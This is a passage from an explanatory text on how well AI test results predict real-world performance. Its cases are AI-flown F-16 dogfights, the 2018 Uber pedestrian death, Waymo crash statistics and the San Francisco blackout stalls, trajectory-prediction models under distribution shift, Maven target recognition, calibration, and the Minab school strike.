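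The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. It is unclear how many of these changes corrected errors learned in simulation and how many dealt with safety rules or the aircraft's systems. The agents that flew against a human pilot in September 2023 therefore differed from those that had left the simulator the previous December, and even more from the 2020 winner, so their flights cannot confirm that the five-nil score predicted performance in real flight.

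DARPA's *ACE* page claims the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 at close range, and says the demonstrations continued in 2024. Edwards Air Force Base presents the dogfights as proof that such software can fly safely in a very complex situation. Neither claims that the AI fought better than the human pilot, and the programme published no score for the live engagements. To calculate an SRCC for air combat, researchers would need to test several agents in both the simulator and the aircraft, without changing the agents in between.

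## Driverless cars outside the conditions they were tested in

The X-62A flew with two pilots on board in case its software failed. When Uber tested driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona, it had only one employee in the car as a backup. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, while the employee behind the wheel was looking down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

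| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
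| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as driving along the lane for a vehicle in a lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was walking towards the car's lane. When it did predict a collision, it held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause needless emergency stops. After that second, the car could not stop in time within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the employee grabbed the wheel, a fiftieth of a second before impact.

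From 45 mph, the braking that Uber allowed would have stopped the car in about 42 metres, a distance the car would cover in a little over two seconds at that speed. The sensors had therefore detected the woman early enough for the car to stop, but the system failed to predict where she would go.

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and the software assigned no goal to people away from a crosswalk. Whether someone intends to cross at such a place nearly determines their path, but the software did not model this intention, which makes it similar to the broken leg in Meehl's example. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did in this crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes,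 and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

The NTSB listed the employee's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But the employee was monitoring a car in which she rarely had to intervene, on a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

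### What test miles can prove

If a fleet completes 50,000 runs without hitting a pedestrian, how rare can we conclude that such collisions are? Suppose the chance of a failure on each run, or in each mile, is $r$, and failures are independent. The chance of $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, we need enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

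$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\approx\frac{3}{r}.$$

So 50,000 clean runs support only the claim that a collision happens less than once in about 17,000 runs.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a lower rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 people would die. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate a lower injury rate. RAND's *With Driverless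 Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that nobody may be able to measure the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

The calculation also assumes that future miles resemble the tested ones. Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), describes this condition as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". For a car, the way it is used includes its surroundings and the pattern of driving. Developers break the condition whenever they update the software or open a service in a new city.

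Even in the same city with the same software, the total mileage is little evidence of how safe the cars are in rare conditions. Suppose 0.1% of the 275 million miles, or 275,000 miles, were driven during power cuts and no one died. The 95% upper limit on the death rate during power cuts would then be $3/275{,}000$ per mile, or a thousand times the human average. If none of the miles were driven during an earthquake, the test sets no limit on the death rate during earthquakes.

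### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes the taxis' crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Both include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
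|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human rates come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes, excluding those on freeways. Waymo reweights these rates toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which is a form of importance weighting. It also adjusts the human injury rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

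The company's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Its main results were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, in the trade publication eWeek.

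In Waymo's latest figures, its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% lower than the human benchmark. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the benchmark.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence, and they depend less on Waymo's choices. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer technology in general explains little of the difference.

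A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Driverless-car companies must report even contacts too slight for most drivers to call the police, so the researchers had to judge which ones an ordinary person would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Their selection was subjective, but if they had wrongly dismissed as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human one.

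The averages combine cities with different results. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco results are compatible because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and covers fewer miles. But Waymo's figure also depends on an unusually high human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own injury crash rates in the two cities are similar.

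Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and there has been at least one in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have no more than one death in that distance about a fifth of the time. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, since Waymo's total implies more than 180 injury crashes, while over 1,000 would be expected at the benchmark rate.

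### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across a large area. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of an intersection.

Waymo's cars could handle a single dark traffic light. They treat it as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars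 waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten employees, who can each answer one request for help a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If each car sends one request in every ten hours of driving, the employees get 100 an hour and answer almost immediately. Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 3,000 requests an hour, five times what the employees can answer. Cars stand still while they wait, so the queue grows until only 200 are moving and sending 600 requests an hour, which the employees can keep up with. The other 800 wait an average of 80 minutes each.

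Doubling the staff in this example would still leave 600 cars waiting. The queue disappears only if each car sends a request less than once every 100 minutes, or if there are five times the original staff. Reducing requests is therefore a sensible remedy, and Waymo tried it first. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively.

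Earlier tests did not account for the number of other cars sending help requests at the same time. No sensor on the car measures that number, and it stays close to zero when a developer tests one car at one traffic light that has lost power. A thousand successful tests of that kind would not have revealed the problem, because the employee would have answered promptly every time.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, which may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, but crash rates would not include any of these incidents.

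Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and told its cars to pull over. At a hearing in March 2026, it apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software, given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training, and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote employees it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity to respond. At a meeting with California's regulator in January, the company had also withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Without this information, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes would be enough for another power cut of the same size.

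### When a whole fleet fails at once

The formula for test miles treats failures as independent. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of stalling on any given day. If they stall independently, an average of one car stalls per day, and ten or more would stall on the same day about once in nine million days. If they all stall together on one day in a thousand, the average is still one per day, but the whole fleet stops about every three years. A city can easily work around one stalled car a day, but a stall of the whole fleet could block its streets during an emergency. A company that reported only stalls per car per day would give the same figure in both cases.

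Ice or fog can cause many human drivers to fail at once, but cars in a driverless fleet also run the same software and wait for the same few employees. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports fears that stalled cars would hinder evacuation after a major earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply, so software that can handle power cuts would solve only part of the problem.

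Cars that run the same software can also share ordinary driving errors. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Unlike one person's mistake, a software fault can lead any car in the fleet to repeat the error wherever the same situation occurs. However, one successful update also corrects every car.

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. Roadworks can change which lanes are open from one day to the next, so a road the fleet has driven thousands of times may become unfamiliar. NHTSA's data contained no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company restricted where its cars drove before a known weakness had caused a recorded crash there.

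### Simulating rare events

Developers cannot wait for every dangerous situation to happen on the road, so they also simulate them. They can replay a recorded drive with a change, such as a cyclist arriving two seconds earlier, or have a program generate road users who behave badly.

Simulating rare encounters can greatly reduce the driving needed to estimate a driverless car's risk. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. That makes one collision per 100 million miles, so observing 100 collisions on the road would take 10 billion miles. A simulator can run 100,000 of these encounters and produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the risk per encounter to within 20%. Multiplying that risk by how often these encounters happen on real roads gives the risk per mile.

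The frequency of each situation has to come from real roads, and the simulated pedestrians have to behave like real ones. If they step out too late for any driver to stop, the test exaggerates the danger. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to tests with simulated hostile drivers, because a poor result may reflect implausible movements rather than a weakness in the software. As with household robots, developers need to check simulated results against real ones. The estimated risk also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, such as a whole fleet requesting help at once.

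Simulation can quickly expose a poor driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe situations.

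### Predicting other road users in unfamiliar scenes

Uber's software failed to predict where a person would walk. Navarro and colleagues measured how well learned models make such predictions in unfamiliar scenes, using about 45,000 recordings of real traffic from Waymo's public dataset. A model receives the recent movements of the road users, usually with a map, and predicts six paths for each road user it has to track. The main measure of error is the distance between the road user's true final position and the closest of the six predicted final positions.

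The researchers divided the existing scenes in different ways and retrained each model for each division, always keeping 15% of the scenes for the final test. One test set was a random sample, another contained the scenes that scored highest for danger to the car, and a third had unusual road layouts. For the fourth, they took the scenes with the most bystanders (road users who had no influence on the car) and removed the bystanders. Ideally, this should not change the predictions for the car. The table gives the average change for five models between familiar scenes and the test set. A collision here means that a predicted path comes within 25 cm of another road user's actual path.

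| Test scenes | Change in final error (%) | Change in collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Bystanders removed | +21.1 | −21.9 |
| Most dangerous | +10.9 | +25.6 |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0 | −5.4 |

Of the three shifts, the one to dangerous scenes increased error the least, but it was the only one that increased collisions. A developer who looked only at distance error would have considered it the mildest. Removing bystanders reduced collisions, but it also left fewer road users to collide with.

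Some of these losses could come from harder scenes rather than unfamiliar ones. One of the five models is deliberately simple and uses only the car's own past movement, not the map or other traffic. Its final error fell by 4.6% on the unusual layouts, many of which were straight roads with few crossings. The other four models' errors rose by 8% to 37% on these layouts even though the roads seem to have been easier, so unfamiliarity is the more likely cause. On the dangerous scenes the simple model's error rose by 3%, so difficulty may explain part of the loss. Training a second model on some of the dangerous scenes, as Koh and colleagues did with wheat, would help to separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

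The models that lost the least performance under shift were worse choices than some that lost more. Navarro and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy relative to the simple model and by how well they kept their own performance under shift, and the two rankings were almost the reverse of each other. The simple model was very stable, but its final error on the dangerous scenes was about 11 metres, compared with 2.4 metres for Wayformer, the most accurate model. AutoBot, the smallest of the other four, had the largest relative rise in collisions on those scenes, 45%, from a rate of 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's collision rate rose by only 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%, but was still more than twice AutoBot's after the shift.

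These scores compare predicted paths with recorded movements, and no car acts on the predictions. In traffic, a wrong prediction can make a car brake or swerve, and other drivers then react. An error in one of these tests therefore does not necessarily mean a crash on the road, but even a small error can have large consequences there.

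## Military target recognition in exercises and in the field

Soldiers park their vehicles under trees, cover them with nets or set out decoys to fool software that searches for them, whereas other road users rarely try to fool a driverless car. Armed forces also have less data for training this software, because filming pedestrians from every angle is much easier than photographing a rival's missile launchers.

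### Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. That December the project sent its first product, an algorithm that identified objects in video from reconnaissance drones, to the Middle East. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week of combat trials the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

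The *Maven Smart System* is a software platform that combines the output of such algorithms with other intelligence. CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition models label possible targets in drone video and satellite images, and these appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The platform displays them alongside radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The platform also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit a chosen target. People check the labels, decide what to attack and order the strike.

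Each step can go wrong separately. A recognition model may label a lorry as a tank. A map entry may be out of date, which is the leading explanation for the American strike on an Iranian school in 2026. A commander may order an attack on a correctly identified vehicle that is not worth the ammunition. Better image recognition would prevent only the first of these errors.

Most claims made for Maven concern the speed of the whole targeting process. CSIS credits it with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). She adds that the process has become so fast that people are losing the ability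 to check it. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Neither Manson nor CSIS gives error rates at different speeds, which would help settle the question.

### Speed on the practice range

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to a development exercise in June 2023. In the exercises, participants look for possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those that would be unlawful to attack, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. They start with basic simulations and finish by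 firing live rounds at practice targets.

Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. Army leaders now want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

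Much of the saving comes from ending clerical work. CSIS quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. An exercise can measure this kind of gain well, because the time needed to pass a detection to a gun crew depends little on how hard the target was to see.

The Scarlet Dragon exercise is much weaker evidence about target recognition. Practice targets have no crew to hide them, and the organisers know what and where they are. The Department of War describes the exercise as a "minimum-risk environment", and a participant in the December 2025 round liked that it had no defined timelines or deliverables. That suits people who want to try out ideas, but to estimate accuracy in war they would need bad weather, camouflaged targets and an opponent trying to deceive them.

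The number of other objects in view also matters. Suppose recognition software finds 60% of tanks and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other objects. On a practice range with 10 tanks and 100 other objects, it flags six tanks and usually nothing else, so almost every flag is correct. In a region with 10 tanks and 100,000 civilian vehicles, it flags six tanks and about 100 civilian vehicles, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. The software is as good at telling a tank from a car as it was on the range, but tanks are a much smaller share of the objects in view. This is label shift, like the change in flu cases between October and January.

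### Accuracy in snow and jungle

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures on Maven's accuracy, which other outlets have summarised differently. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, uses the 60% and 84% figures for identifying tanks and the 30% figure for snow. Neither account gives the number of images or how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, so the 60% may be only the share of tanks it found.

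*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. People have the same shape in Afghanistan and the Philippines, so the models probably depended on how people contrasted with the background, much as a classifier may tell cows from camels by the pasture or sand around them.

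Analysts do better than Maven on the same images, but they cannot look at every image. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly over a collection of images and analysts had time to view 5% of it, they would see 50 tanks and recognise 42. If software searched the whole collection and found 600 tanks, and the analysts confirmed 84% of those, they would identify 504. Even if snow cut the share of tanks the software found to 30%, they would identify 252, six times as many as without the software.

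This calculation assumes that analysts have time to check all the false alarms too, and that snow does not affect their own accuracy. Analysts can also correct the software's errors only in images they open. In the snow, the software flags 300 tanks, and the analysts may never look at the images of the other 700. If they don't, commanders who assume that areas without yellow boxes are empty could overlook those tanks.

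### Ninety per cent confident, 25% correct

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. It was correct perhaps 25% of the time when it had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above.

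The 90% in the headline is the program's own estimate, not a measured success rate. Simpson said of the program, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He may have meant that its average stated confidence was 90%, or that it was confident in nine cases out of ten. The 25% refers to a test Simpson was describing, although Military Times calls it accuracy in "real conditions".

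A program's confidence is *calibrated* if it is correct in 90% of the cases where it states 90%, and likewise for every other value. Simpson did not explain how this program calculated its confidence, but many image classifiers give each class $k$ a score $z_k$ and convert the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, a score difference of 2.2 gives 90% confidence in the higher-scoring class. The formula only compares the available classes and does not measure whether the image resembles the training images. A missile seen from a new angle can therefore get a much higher score for the wrong class than for the right one.

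If a program stated 90% confidence every time but got three out of four answers wrong, the common safeguard of sending uncertain cases to a person would fail. A rule that referred every case below 80% confidence, for example, would refer none. Methods that estimate accuracy on new data from a model's confidence would also fail.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic recognition. But his account doesn't establish which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Testing all eight combinations of old and new conditions would separate their effects, but images for each combination are scarce. Forces may have plenty of overhead images but few from other angles, which nobody needed before. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images made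 from real ones. As with simulated storms, someone then has to check that training on these images improves accuracy on real ones.

### An enemy who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy can adapt to targeting software, and one who learns that vehicles in the open attract fire will hide more of them. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged".

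Suppose software finds 80% of vehicles in the open and 20% of those under nets. In an exercise where one vehicle in ten has a net, it finds 74% overall. If the enemy then covers nine in ten, it finds 26%, even though neither rate has changed. The exercise would have provided enough information to predict this drop if someone had reported the two rates separately. But if a new kind of net lowered the 20% rate, no past data would show by how much.

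The straight-line relationships between accuracy on old and new data can't be relied on here either. Miller and colleagues' proof of such a relationship doesn't hold if an adversary chooses the change in the data after seeing the classifier, and an army does roughly that when it studies which of its vehicles survive.

Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting is effective in large offensives, where vehicles move without camouflage. He and every other Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. They want to give operators less to do over time, so their caution reflects how well the software works now.

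### Overheating at Fort Irwin

An exercise can include an opponent who is free to act. In July 2026, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allied countries spent ten days at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. They tested more than 90 technologies, including a prototype command network called Next Generation Command and Control. An Army unit based at Fort Irwin played the enemy, and soldiers reported that it jammed their drones' video links.

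Most of the reported problems were with equipment. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) describes satellite terminals that overheated and carried less data until soldiers cooled the antennas with wet T-shirts. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone overheated if it flew too long. Other drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges. One team of scouts set out with 11 batteries for a single drone, found the load exhausting and settled on two.

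These problems, such as drones landing because they were too hot, were not prediction errors. The published accounts contain little evidence about image recognition, because the soldiers mostly did the recognising themselves. Some of the drones could track a target automatically, but the soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets by looking at the video. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that they flew the drones for short periods and did not make full use of the AI tools. The exercise is therefore not proof that military AI either misreads unfamiliar terrain or copes with it.

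Equipment problems can cause recognition errors, because desert dust on a lens or a jammed video link changes the images that the recognition software receives. Recognition errors are harder to notice than equipment problems. An overheated antenna slows the network, so soldiers inspect the antenna, but a wrong label with 90% confidence looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

Finding faults is, for the Army, one of the purposes of such events. Before the exercise, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature had just reached 106°F (41°C) and that the heat brought "a whole new aspect" to using electronics. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said afterwards that the exercise had let the Army test companies' claims about their products, according to Sky News Arabia. Brigadier General Shane Taylor told Breaking Defense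 that a wet T-shirt may be a better solution than equipment at four times the price. Officials called the exercise a success, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that they will extend parts of the network to more units and may drop other parts.

This is a reasonable way to treat a prototype, as long as evaluators can tell what went wrong. That was sometimes difficult at Fort Irwin. The Army kept company staff out of the training area to see how soldiers managed alone, and the maker of another drone complained that operators had received very little training. Either the machine or its user could therefore have caused a crash or delay. The Army's testers compared soldiers' complaints with digital logs from the network and were still working on the results in August. They could test image recognition similarly, by comparing each label with the vehicle that was there. This is much easier in an exercise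 than in a war, because the organisers can find out where both sides' vehicles were.

Conditions that are hard on equipment are not necessarily hard for recognition software. The first Project Convergence took place in the Arizona desert in 2020, when it was hot enough to burst aircraft tyres on the runway. General Ross Coffman told C4ISRNET (2020) that if the Army could accomplish its mission there, it could do so almost anywhere on Earth. That is a fair inference about whether tyres and radios can withstand heat, because few places are hotter. But success in a desert does not show that image recognition will work in a jungle or a snowfield, and models that worked in Afghanistan failed in the Philippines.

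### Data, judgment and retraining at the front

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so raises the value of two things prediction depends on, good data and clear judgment about what to do with the result. A business that handles many similar orders for an agreed purpose often has both. In war, the data may be scarce or false, and people may disagree about the aim. They expect armed forces that adopt AI to need more complicated organisations, and their enemies to attack the data and the judgment. They conclude that AI makes people more important in war.

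A soldier at Fort Irwin described such a decision to DefenseScoop. The Bolt-M drone explodes when it strikes, so an operator who uses it on a few soldiers has nothing left for an armoured vehicle that appears later. Suppose there is a 30% chance of meeting such a vehicle, and destroying it is worth five times as much as hitting the soldiers. Saving the drone is then worth 1.5 times as much as using it now. A model might estimate the 30%, but the factor of five depends on the mission's purpose, so better recognition would not change it. If the commander sets the factor at two instead, striking at once is worth more than waiting.

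Others see the same failures as a reason to field systems sooner. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has urged the forces to buy products that are ready rather than wait for technological perfection, Sky News Arabia reports. A practice range in North Carolina is unlikely to have Ukrainian snow or tanks without turrets, so developers may discover such problems only when they send the software to a war. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, told the New York Times that Ukraine "became our laboratory", York reports.

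Scarlet Dragon provides some evidence that quick correction can work. Its developers released improvements every 90 days, tested them in the next exercise and sometimes gave the same task to competing companies. Soldiers told Probasco that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. Engineers from Palantir, the main software contractor, accompanied the corps on deployments abroad. In 2020 the Army planned to train about 25 of its own personnel to write software and do data science closer to combat, according to Government Executive (2020).

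Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed a loss of accuracy, which she considers justified scepticism. Switching them off protects operators from false alarms, which they can see on the screen, but protects them less from missed targets.

Missed targets also make retraining harder. *Point, click, destroy* says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. If the new images come from past detections, they will over-represent the targets that the software already detects well. For example, if there are 100 vehicles in the open and 100 under nets, software with the detection rates from the earlier example finds 80 and 20 of them. Nets then cover half of the real vehicles but only a fifth of those in the new training set. To correct this, someone has to find the hidden vehicles by other means, such as intercepted signals or a search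 of captured ground.

How long a correction lasts depends on what caused the problem. Snow returns every winter, so a model that has learned to recognise tanks in snow will remain useful, but if an enemy changes camouflage every month, an update that takes 90 days could be obsolete before it arrives.

Systems need retraining least when their target cannot change. York cites a source who told CNN that long-range Ukrainian drones carry a computer with satellite and terrain data, which lets them strike precisely even when their signals are jammed. Planners set the route in advance, and Ukraine has used such drones against Russian oil refineries. The drones' task is much easier than searching for a tank under a net, because the hills and the refinery do not move after the data are collected.

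## The Minab school strike: a fact missing from the data

A building's use can change, though a refinery's usually doesn't. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, a building that once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) became the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American targeting database still listed the site as military.

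### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Zee News reports that images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

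In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

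Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had produced the strike coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

Counts of the dead differ. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The Pentagon's unreleased inquiry puts the number of children at 123, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Hindustan Times. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. If 168 is the total number of deaths and not the number of children, the counts mostly agree.

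### Why better recognition or more speed would not have helped

The missing variable was the building's present use, which largely determines whether it is a lawful target. The database contained only its former use.

Suppose that each year a military site has a probability $c$ of passing into civilian use, and that nobody updates its record. After $a$ years, the record is still correct with probability

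$$(1-c)^a.$$

If $c$ is 0.2% and the records are ten years old, 98% of them are still correct. Among 1,000 such targets, about 20 would no longer be military. A planner who was 98% confident in each record would be perfectly calibrated but would not know which 20 to remove. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the Minab site's classification stayed high throughout the targeting process, according to The New Indian Express. High confidence may be reasonable for old records as a group, but it does not remove the need to check each building.

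The strike appears to have used stored coordinates, so better image recognition would not have corrected the record. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, reached the same conclusion, though he has no inside knowledge of the case.

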